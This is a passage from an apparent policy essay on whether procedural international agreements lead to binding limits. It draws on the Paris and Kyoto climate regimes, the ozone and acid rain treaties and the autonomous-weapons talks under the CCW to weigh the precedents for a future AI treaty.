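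A single year's figure can mislead. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of UNEP's summary, shows emissions falling by 0.1 billion tonnes in 2025. Fossil fuel emissions rose that year, but a drop of about half a billion tonnes in land-use emissions offset the rise. That drop was partly due to 2025 having fewer wildfires than 2024.

Comparing countries is more informative than looking at total emissions, and Aichele and Felbermayr did roughly this for Kyoto. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries added 7.2 billion. Nearly all of them belonged to the Paris Agreement for most of that time, so membership cannot explain why emissions fell in some countries and rose in others.

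Defenders of the Paris Agreement prefer to look at projected warming, which has fallen. *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, in the Vietnamese environmental magazine Tạp chí Môi trường, draws on UNEP's 2025 edition and puts the projection at the time of the agreement at 3–3.5°C. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts it at around 4°C. The latest estimate, in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), is 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The projection under current policies is therefore 0.2 to 1.2°C lower than at the time of the agreement, depending on the starting figure.

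Such projections can change for reasons unrelated to policy. The estimates in UNEP's 2025 edition were 0.3 degrees lower than the previous year's, and a change of method accounted for a third of the drop, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. In 2026 the gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow, but mainly because UNEP had removed the American pledge from its calculations.

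Progress also seems to have stalled. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if countries fully implemented their pledges, so the 2026 figure of 2.6°C is worse. UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that rates national targets, had already found little change in the outlook for four years, according to NewClimate Institute's *CAT global update*.

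There is better evidence that national policies work. According to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026), UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies for its 2026 report and found that many had cut emissions. Since the Paris Agreement, renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than forecasters expected, and solar power seven times faster. It is uncertain how much of this governments did because of the agreement. A duty to publish a target every five years gives environment ministries an argument to use against finance ministries, and gives investors a rough idea of where policy is heading. But governments also subsidised solar panels to build up their own industries and to import less fuel.

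### How well the five-yearly cycle works

Instead of binding caps, the Paris Agreement requires each country's new target to improve on its last. Targets for 2035 were due in 2025. By that September, 60 countries responsible for 63% of global emissions had submitted or announced one, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). They included ten members of the G20 group of large economies, and none of the ten had strengthened its 2030 target. By the time of UNEP's 2026 edition, about two thirds of all countries had submitted new targets.

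Most governments carry out the procedure, though many do it late, but their targets are still far too weak. If countries met all of them, emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP's current benchmark path, which keeps the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as is still possible, requires a 45% cut.

UNEP also had to redefine that path. Earlier editions measured pledges against scenarios in which warming exceeded 1.5°C by less than a tenth of a degree. UNEP now considers such a small overshoot impossible and uses a scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. Governments have therefore already missed one of their climate deadlines, with a working procedure for raising ambition in place and after a period of binding caps.

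### The court's opinion on national targets

In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice rejected the view that the Paris Agreement lets states choose any target they like. If it did, the agreement would be purely procedural by the test used earlier for AI rules, because a government could do everything the agreement requires and still let its industries emit without limit.

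The UN General Assembly had asked the Court what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what follows if they fail to do it. The judges answered unanimously, which the American Society of International Law says has happened in only five advisory opinions in nearly 80 years, including this one. According to Manila Bulletin's *What the ICJ says on nations’ climate duties* (2025), they confirmed that states have binding duties to prepare, communicate, maintain and account for a national target. Targets must grow more demanding over time and reflect a country's highest possible ambition.

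The Court also found that states have only limited discretion over the content of their targets. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a target must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. A state must use its best efforts at home to achieve it, a standard of care the Court described as stringent. A government that sets a trivial target, or sets a serious one and ignores it, may therefore be in breach.

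Under the Court's reading, the Paris Agreement imposes a duty that falls between a procedural obligation and a substantive limit. Compliance depends on whether a government tried hard enough given its means, and governments will disagree about that, whereas under Kyoto anyone could compare a country's emissions with its cap. Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) notes that the opinion is authoritative but not binding. The pledges that followed it were not noticeably stronger.

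Even so, the opinion helps defenders of procedural-first agreements, because it shows that a vague duty can become more demanding without a new protocol or another round of ratification. If an AI convention obliged states to take "appropriate measures" against loss of control, a court might later find that allowing certain training runs breached that duty. This would take time, as the climate proceedings lasted about two years and the General Assembly asked its question more than seven years after the Paris conference. Judges would also need an agreed goal more specific than "safe" AI to measure policies against, as they had with 1.5°C.

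### The American withdrawals and the failure in Antalya

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. The second took effect in January 2026, and UNEP estimated in 2025 that it would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. The Trump administration is also working to pull the country out of the UN's other climate work. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, 70% of the total increase among countries whose emissions went up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

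Critics can fairly cite the United States' withdrawals as a failure of the Paris Agreement, but the withdrawals don't show that limits-first agreements work better. Kyoto had binding caps and was no better at holding reluctant governments, since the United States refused to ratify it and Canada left. The withdrawals from Paris are stronger evidence against the defenders' argument about participation. Negotiators had shaped the agreement around what the United States could accept, down to a single verb, and it still left when its government changed. Mild duties made the agreement easy to join, but they also meant that leaving had little practical consequence.

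COP31, the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, also went badly. Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun (2026), in *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal*, report that the European Union and others rejected the final text because they thought it too weak. It was the first UN climate conference since Copenhagen to end without a main agreement, according to Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026). The dispute was mostly about whether the text should repeat a 2023 commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Oil producers led by Saudi Arabia opposed naming fossil fuels, and the draft left them out. Officials close to the Turkish presidency said instead that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels and that the EU then raised objections about trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues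 despite final pact deadlock*).

The collapse had little legal effect. The rejected text was a "cover decision", a political statement that sums up a conference. It would not have capped any country's emissions, and countries' duties under the Paris Agreement are the same without it. The parties also agreed on 36 separate agenda items, including rules for carbon markets and further work on climate finance.

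The subject of the dispute is more relevant to the ceiling premise than the collapse is. More than three decades after adopting the framework convention, governments were still arguing about whether to name the main cause of climate change in a non-binding text. The previous conference, in Brazil, had avoided the subject by launching a voluntary scheme to improve national plans, which McDonnell (2025), in *COP30 falls short of ambitious deal*, described as "more plans to make plans". The decision rule is part of the reason. Governments never agreed on a voting procedure for these conferences, so they decide by consensus, and any one of nearly 200 countries can block a text, as Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* explains.

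In Antalya, though, the countries that blocked the text wanted a stronger one. The EU argued that consensus alone did not justify accepting a weak outcome, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. This goes against the idea that a process makes its members content with whatever it produces. But blocking the text did not get them a stronger one, and the next conference is not until November 2027.

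### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Climate history is relevant here because climate change and advanced AI pose a similar political problem. A country that limits its own emissions or AI development bears the burden itself but shares the benefit with everyone, and it worries that its rivals will gain an advantage. The two problems also differ greatly, and some of the differences make limits on AI look more achievable than limits on emissions.

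The main difference between climate and AI treaties is the number of countries that have to agree. Every economy burns fossil fuels, and even the G20 countries account for only about three quarters of emissions. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and they depend on chips from very few manufacturers. Those two governments could settle most of what an AI treaty needs to cover without a conference of nearly 200 states and its consensus rule. But each government's participation also matters far more than it does in a climate treaty. The American exit from the Paris Agreement added about a tenth of a degree to projected warming, whereas an American exit from an AI treaty would leave a large share of the leading developers outside it.

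Cutting emissions means replacing power stations, cars and boilers, and voters notice the expense. A cap on the largest AI training runs would directly affect a few companies, and everyone else could keep using existing models. But governments may see the most advanced AI as a source of military power, and they rarely see coal that way. They would also give up benefits, such as new medicines, that nobody can estimate well in advance.

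Solar and wind power have become so cheap that cutting emissions costs much less now than in 1997, so a government that refused a cap then might accept a similar one today. Limits on AI will probably become harder to accept instead, as companies and armies come to rely on it. Better safety methods might help as solar power did, if they let developers build powerful systems without the danger. Limits would then be less necessary, but negotiators can't count on that.

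Harm from climate change is fairly easy to measure. Scientists can track the temperature and the concentration of carbon dioxide, and estimate how much warming another tonne will cause. The risk that an AI system escapes human control has no comparable measure, and experts disagree about whether it is serious, so a threshold is harder to agree on. Visible harm might not bring agreement either, since the Antalya talks collapsed in a year of climate-linked disasters from Europe to Nepal and Indonesia. But those disasters had no single culprit, and an AI accident that investigators could trace to one company's model might move governments faster.

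The comparison with climate supports the critics on pace. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, which is harmful but gradual and predictable. Over the same period, the algorithmic trend that Scher and colleagues cite would cut the computation needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about 240. If an AI treaty followed Kyoto's schedule, its first cap would apply to a technology that the negotiators could not have described when they started. Part of Kyoto's delay was avoidable, since ratification took much longer than negotiation. Two governments acting alone could move faster, but they would have to move many times faster to keep up with AI.

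Climate change and AI differ most in whether a late start can be repaired. After missing the 1.5°C limit, governments can still try to return to it by removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years' worth of emissions. UNEP doubts that removal on this scale is feasible, and some losses, such as those of ice sheets and coral reefs, may be permanent. But every tonne of emissions avoided helps, even after the deadline. AI is similar under the gradual version of the deadline premise, in which late limits cost more and achieve less. Under the stark version, AI has no equivalent of carbon removal, because nobody could regain control of a system once it was lost.

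## The ozone and acid rain treaties

Defenders of procedural-first agreements have two stronger precedents than climate change. In March 1985, governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts, and thirty months later they agreed to binding ones. On acid rain, they adopted a convention in 1979 and, in 1985, a protocol requiring a 30% cut in sulphur emissions. They later tightened both sets of limits. Production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals has since almost ceased, and Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions are at least 80% below their peak.

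These cases show that a regime can move quickly from process to limits. Defenders usually also claim that the process helps bring about the limits. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, give the usual reasons. Research and monitoring reduce disagreement about the problem, states can try out a policy before making it binding, and they come to trust an institution once they have watched it work. But Bodansky and Diringer also write that this progression is not inevitable, because it depends partly on whether governments become more willing to act. The question for each treaty is therefore whether the process or something else made governments more willing.

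### What the Vienna Convention required

The chemicals at issue were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway independently banned most CFC spray cans around 1980. By 1983, output of the two main CFCs was 21% below its 1974 peak, according to *Facing a Distant Threat*, a statement by UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba. He warned that the underlying trends were disturbing, because spray cans accounted for the fall and other uses were still growing.

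Articles 3 to 5 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* oblige states to cooperate in research, monitor the ozone layer, exchange information and report on what they have done. Article 2 also requires them to adopt "appropriate" measures to control activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer or are likely to. This resembles a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that brings a limit into effect. But the convention did not say who would make the finding or what cut would follow. In practice, a state could meet its research and reporting obligations without limiting its production of CFCs.

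### A protocol already under negotiation

The convention had no limits because governments had tried to agree on some and failed. The *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985) records that in May 1984 the UNEP governing council asked the group to complete the convention as far as possible and to keep drafting a protocol on CFCs. Two camps then blocked each other, each proposing a rule that would require little of its own members. According to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that draws on the account of the American negotiator Richard Benedick, the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland wanted a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC spray cans, and several of them already had bans of their own. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and its producers had capacity to spare.

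Governments meeting in Vienna adopted the convention without the CFC protocol and resolved to keep negotiating. A draft of the resolution, in a UNEP conference paper, noted the working group's "considerable progress" on the protocol. The final version called for a conference to adopt it, in 1987 if possible. Within days, the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that work on the protocol would continue (Hansard, 1985).

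The Vienna Convention did not enter into force until September 1988, a year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. During the protocol's negotiation, the convention's reporting and research duties did not yet bind any government, and its conference of the parties, which can adopt protocols under Article 8, had never met. Any procedural contribution to the protocol came from the negotiating mandate and UNEP's work, neither of which depended on ratification.

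That work helped the negotiators. UNEP's scientific committee gave them summaries of the research, and a two-part workshop in 1986 reviewed CFC production and use, then compared ways of controlling CFCs, according to UNEP's record of the talks. Participants later credited the second part, an informal meeting in Virginia, with easing the dispute between the two camps.

For AI, this precedent supports signing a procedural text while negotiators keep working on a draft of the limits, with a target date. That is narrower than defenders tend to suggest, because it doesn't show that a convention will produce limits if governments sign it and leave the limits to a future conference.

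### What changed between 1985 and 1987

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Scientists did not establish that CFCs were responsible until after the Montreal conference, and Benedick maintained that the hole did not drive the negotiations. But it did alarm the public, and that alarm probably had some effect.

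The treaty did not contribute to the discovery of the ozone hole, because the survey had been measuring ozone at Halley since the 1950s. The discovery is a good argument for long-term monitoring, which procedural agreements often support, but here a national institute did the monitoring without such an agreement.

Industry also changed its position. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The American industry's lobby group then supported an international limit on growth but did not ask for cuts. In March 1988, six months after the Montreal conference, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. When governments agreed on the cuts, substitutes for many uses were not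 yet available, and the cuts gave companies a reason to develop them.

American producers came to support international limits on CFCs largely because they expected regulation at home. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, which then had to decide whether to introduce new CFC rules. If rules were coming, the companies wanted their European and Japanese competitors to face them too.

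The American government proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) describes the United States as a strong and early supporter of controls and Britain as much more reluctant. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) points out that for some countries, including the United States, cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if they acted alone. American officials expected the cuts to prevent millions of deaths from skin cancer over the long term, at a modest cost. Such a government gains from acting whatever the others do, so it does not need years of reporting and consultation to learn to trust them.

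Relatively few parties had to agree on the essentials, since a small number of chemical companies, mostly in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, made most of the world's CFCs. To discourage other countries from staying outside the protocol, Article 4 banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force and restricted exports to them from 1993. Once the main producers had joined, a country outside the protocol risked losing both suppliers and customers. According to UNEP's record of one session, awareness was growing that negotiators had to settle trade with non-members as early as possible. Developing countries could delay the cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change.

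The formal talks began in December 1986 and took only nine months. They would probably have taken longer without a draft text, a scientific committee and a conference date. But the main pressures for cuts came from outside the process, from the Antarctic measurements, the American lawsuit and the expected benefit to the United States. The process let governments act on these pressures quickly, though there is much less evidence that it created them.

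### Tightening the cuts without ratification

The original Montreal Protocol froze CFC consumption in industrialised countries at its 1986 level from mid-1989 and required cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The 50% cut would apply "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority that also represented two thirds of the parties' consumption. Opponents therefore had to win a vote to stop the cut, and a deadlock would leave it in place. Finke's proposal for AI has the same kind of default.

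The treaty also has an unusual way of tightening its limits, called the adjustment procedure. Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* sets out the steps:

1. Experts assess the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics, at least every four years.
2. On the basis of these assessments, a party can propose deeper or faster cuts. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
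3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change.
4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties are notified.

The original text also required the majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption, which gave large consumers considerable influence. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, published by UNEP, replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a government that objects knows the others could outvote it.

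Ordinary amendments follow Article 9 of the Vienna Convention. By default, an amendment takes effect only after two thirds of the protocol's parties ratify it, and it binds only those that accept it. The parties used both methods at their meetings in London and Copenhagen, so the two can be compared directly.

| Change | Adopted | In force | Ratification needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| London adjustments: end CFC use by 2000 | June 1990 | March 1991 | No |
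| London Amendment: control more chemicals, create the fund | June 1990 | August 1992 | Yes |
| Copenhagen adjustments: end CFC use by 1996 | November 1992 | September 1993 | No |
| Copenhagen Amendment: control further chemicals | November 1992 | June 1994 | Yes |

The phase-out dates in the table apply to industrialised countries. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took just over eight months to enter into force, and the adjustments of December 1995 took just under eight, going by the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The dates in the table understate the delay for the amendments. China, for example, did not accept the Copenhagen Amendment until 2003, whereas the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties at once, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

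The adjustment procedure can change the amount and timing of cuts only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. This limit probably made the procedure easier for governments to accept, since they knew which industries it could affect. The US Senate approved the protocol, including the adjustment procedure, by 83 votes to none in 1988.

An AI treaty with such a procedure could lower a compute threshold every year or two as algorithms improved, without returning to national parliaments each time. That would solve much of the ratification problem for every tightening after the first. The procedure wouldn't help a convention that only imposed reporting duties, because there would be no limit to adjust. Negotiators could get around this by writing a very high threshold into the first treaty, above anything a developer had yet trained, and letting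 the parties lower it by vote. But a government that opposed all limits on AI would see what it was agreeing to and presumably refuse.

The ozone regime is the best example of an initial agreement that later rules built on. Three years after agreeing to a 50% cut, governments agreed to a complete phase-out, and two years later they moved the phase-out date earlier. But the initial agreement already contained a substantive limit, so the ozone case is strong evidence that a modest binding cut can be tightened and weaker evidence that a duty to report can develop into stricter rules.

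Economists have also disputed whether the protocol changed what countries did. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early CFC cuts were consistent with each country following its own interest. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion. The sceptical view is more plausible for the first few years than for the phase-out as a whole. Many developing countries had no CFC policy before they joined, and they received money to comply, so they probably would not all have phased out the chemicals on their own.

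### The acid rain convention and the 30% cut

Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories turns to acid in the air and can fall in rain hundreds of kilometres away. In the 1960s, scientists linked the acidity of Scandinavian lakes to emissions from elsewhere in Europe. Several governments doubted this until studies between 1972 and 1977 confirmed it (Isaksen, 2018, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*). In 1979, European and North American countries adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. Its parties must "endeavour to limit" air pollution and gradually reduce it "as far as possible".

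The first protocol, from 1984, was entirely procedural. It funded a joint programme that collects emissions data, measures air and rain, and models how pollutants spread (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007, *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*). The second, signed in Helsinki in July 1985, required each party to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. It entered into force in September 1987.

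On the surface, acid rain fits the defenders' account better than ozone does. In 1979, governments disagreed about how serious acid rain was, and Bodansky and Diringer credit the convention's monitoring and research with helping to persuade them. But West Germany, a large emitter, dropped its resistance to strict controls in 1982 because its own forests appeared to be dying, rather than because of that research. Two years later, ten countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%, and the Helsinki protocol turned that promise into a treaty. Britain, Poland and the United States did not join.

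The target was also easier to meet because countries measured their cuts from 1980, so any reductions they had made in the five years before signing counted towards the 30%. Aakvik and Tjøtta find that most countries had already begun to reduce their sulphur emissions by the early 1980s.

### Whether the sulphur protocol changed emissions

Countries that ratified the Helsinki protocol made large cuts, but governments chose whether to join, and those already on course for a 30% cut had the least reason to refuse. Comparing members with non-members may therefore show only which countries were willing to cut, not what effect the protocol had.

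In a 2005 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova examined sulphur emissions in 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. They found that emissions fell significantly in the countries that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, but that the protocol itself had no significant effect. Earlier studies had credited it with extra reductions without accounting for the fact that countries chose whether to join.

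Aakvik and Tjøtta used a longer record, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They compared the change in emissions growth in member countries with the change in the others. Before allowing for differences between countries or years, they estimated that emissions in member countries fell 6.2% a year faster while the protocol applied. Once they allowed each country its own underlying trend, the difference halved to 3.1%, with a standard error of 2.1, so it could have been due to chance.

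In an earlier version of their paper, Aakvik and Tjøtta assigned imaginary protocols to countries at random 1,000 times to see how often an effect as large as their estimate would appear by chance. The answer depended on how they drew the imaginary protocols, and they concluded that the data could not settle the question. In the journal version (2011), they allowed for more flexible national trends and found no significant effect.

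This is weaker evidence against the protocol than it sounds. The study did not establish a reduction of 3.1% a year, but it did not rule one out either, and from 1986 to 1993 that rate would add up to a large reduction of about 22%.

Isaksen finds a large effect. She compared each member country with a "synthetic" counterpart, a weighted mix of countries outside the protocol whose emissions had followed a similar path before 1980. Emissions in the member countries were 23% below those of their synthetic counterparts after five years and 22% below after ten. The published version, Isaksen (2020), also concludes that the protocol reduced emissions well below what they would otherwise have been. She argues that earlier studies missed this partly because their adjustments for national trends absorbed the effect.

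But her result depends on the starting date. She counts from 1980, the baseline year, because countries might have cut early in anticipation of a protocol. When she counts from 1987, when the protocol entered into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. The whole gap she finds five years after 1980 had opened by 1985, the year governments signed the protocol, before any country had a legal duty to cut by 30%.

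If Isaksen is right about anticipation, the convention and the talks that followed it reduced emissions by more than a fifth before any limit applied, which would help the defenders considerably. But she acknowledges another interpretation, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more inclined to ratify. Her method matches countries on their history before 1980, so it can't remove the influence of later events. France, for example, was replacing oil-fired power stations with nuclear ones in those years, mainly for energy security. The second interpretation seems at least as likely, because she identifies member countries by whether they ratified, and most did so after the cuts had happened.

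The evidence is better for the next protocol, signed in Sofia in 1988, which required countries to bring their emissions of nitrogen oxides back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2003), in *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?*, estimate that the protocol increased members' yearly reductions by about 2.4 percentage points. Isaksen, counting from 1987, finds emissions 11% below the comparison after five years and 18% after ten. The gap kept growing after governments had agreed on the limit, which suggests the protocol had some depth, though it does not show that the 1979 convention caused governments to adopt it.

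The link from process to limits is clearest in the Oslo protocol of 1994, which replaced the flat 30% cut in sulphur with a separate ceiling for each country. Negotiators based the ceilings on costs and on a model of how emissions affected different ecosystems, a calculation that depends on years of shared monitoring. Britain, Greece, Ireland and Poland, which had not signed the Helsinki protocol, signed this one. But Isaksen also cites a 2003 study in which Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta calculated that the Oslo targets were very close to what each country would have chosen in its own interest. The monitoring seems to have helped governments agree on tailored limits without making them accept much they did not already want. The Oslo protocol entered into force only in 1998, nineteen years after the convention.

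## The talks on autonomous weapons since 2014

The talks on autonomous weapons are probably the critics' best evidence for the ceiling premise, because they have produced no binding limits in more than twelve years, while the climate, ozone and acid rain regimes all eventually did. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A drone whose remote operator still chooses the target is not autonomous in this sense.

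These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention adopted in 1980. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China, and its five protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Villalobos and Maas propose much the same structure for AI. But the talks test only a minimal form of procedural-first diplomacy, because governments have promised to discuss autonomous weapons but have accepted no duty to report which ones they are building.

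### From informal meetings to an agreed text

Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal group of governmental experts, as the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records, and the group first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not binding and contain no bans. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for using them.

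At the review conference of December 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several campaign groups pressed for treaty negotiations. States agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021), and Amnesty UK blamed Russian and American opposition. Under the new mandate, reprinted in UN (2022), the experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties asked for something more specific, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", in time for the next review conference in November 2026.

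The group met that deadline. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. But American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the draft, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The deadline led the experts to finish their report, as supporters of a timetable for AI protocols would hope, but reluctant governments still did not accept stricter terms.

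### How the November 2026 conference ended

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several competing proposals for the next step. The table compares three of them with the final decision, using details from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based on the conference documents.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
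|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

A clear majority supported the plan for a protocol by 2028 early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then shrank. He works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but his account agrees with the news reports on the main points.

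1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what that term meant.
3. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft told states to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer said that it would be binding.
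4. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Russia had reportedly objected to both.

The conference adopted this last version before dawn on 21 November. The experts must now write, by consensus, a text on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will start on 1 March 2027 and report in 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the parties would decide only at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture.

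The mandate has therefore moved from discussing a problem to drafting a document about it. But it has never included the word "negotiate", and the experts' instructions already included the word "elaborate" in 2021.

### What the military powers want

Russia did the most to block the talks. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had stalled deliberately, while the American delegation had looked for wording everyone could accept. But ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as the main obstacles, because all three opposed a binding result.

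Russia says that existing law is enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States argued in a working paper that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. The point about ratification is a good one, since Kyoto and other protocols took a long time to enter into force. However, the United States also wanted three years to produce a first version, which would use up much of the time saved.

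China's position is less clear. It abstained when a UN committee called for negotiations in October, but Antena 3 lists it among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol in November. The same report describes European and NATO countries as open to a protocol, but lists Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, as preferring a non-binding agreement. A government can be open to a protocol in principle and still prefer something weaker. The count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* therefore measures support for some kind of binding text, and fewer states might sign a strict ban.

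### How consensus keeps the talks open and empty

The CCW decides by consensus, as the climate conferences do, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision, including one on procedure. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference, which ended without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. In 2024, Russia would accept the rules for the annual meeting only if observers faced restrictions, so delegates had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

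A state that wants no limits often does better by continuing such talks than by ending them. If Russia had rejected every text in November, supporters of a treaty would have had an obvious reason to start again in another forum. Because it accepted an empty mandate, cautious governments can say that the matter is being dealt with until 2028. Russia's motives can only be inferred, but its statement to a preparatory meeting in September fits this explanation. In the automatic transcript published as the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate calls the CCW the best platform for the issue, describes discussion in other forums as counterproductive, and asks that the expert group remain "a forum for discussions".

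Treaty supporters could have used the same veto, as the European Union did when it rejected a weak text at the Antalya climate talks. In Geneva, they instead conceded one point after another. The experts' mandate was expiring, so the talks would have ended if no decision had been reached. The Paris Agreement's duties, by contrast, continued after Antalya. One diplomat from a pro-treaty country called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse", according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

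Limits are possible under the consensus rule, since the same forum banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war. But few armies were counting on those lasers, whereas the United States promised in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The consensus rule is therefore only one cause of the deadlock. Even if a majority vote had produced a protocol, the United States and Russia could still have refused to join it.

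Autonomous weapons moved closer to ordinary use during the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflicts, though not yet widely. Outsiders often cannot tell how much a human was involved in an attack. Still, a ban agreed in 2028 would require some armies to give up weapons that were mostly hypothetical in 2014, which fits the gradual version of the deadline premise.

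### The General Assembly and the Secretary-General's deadline

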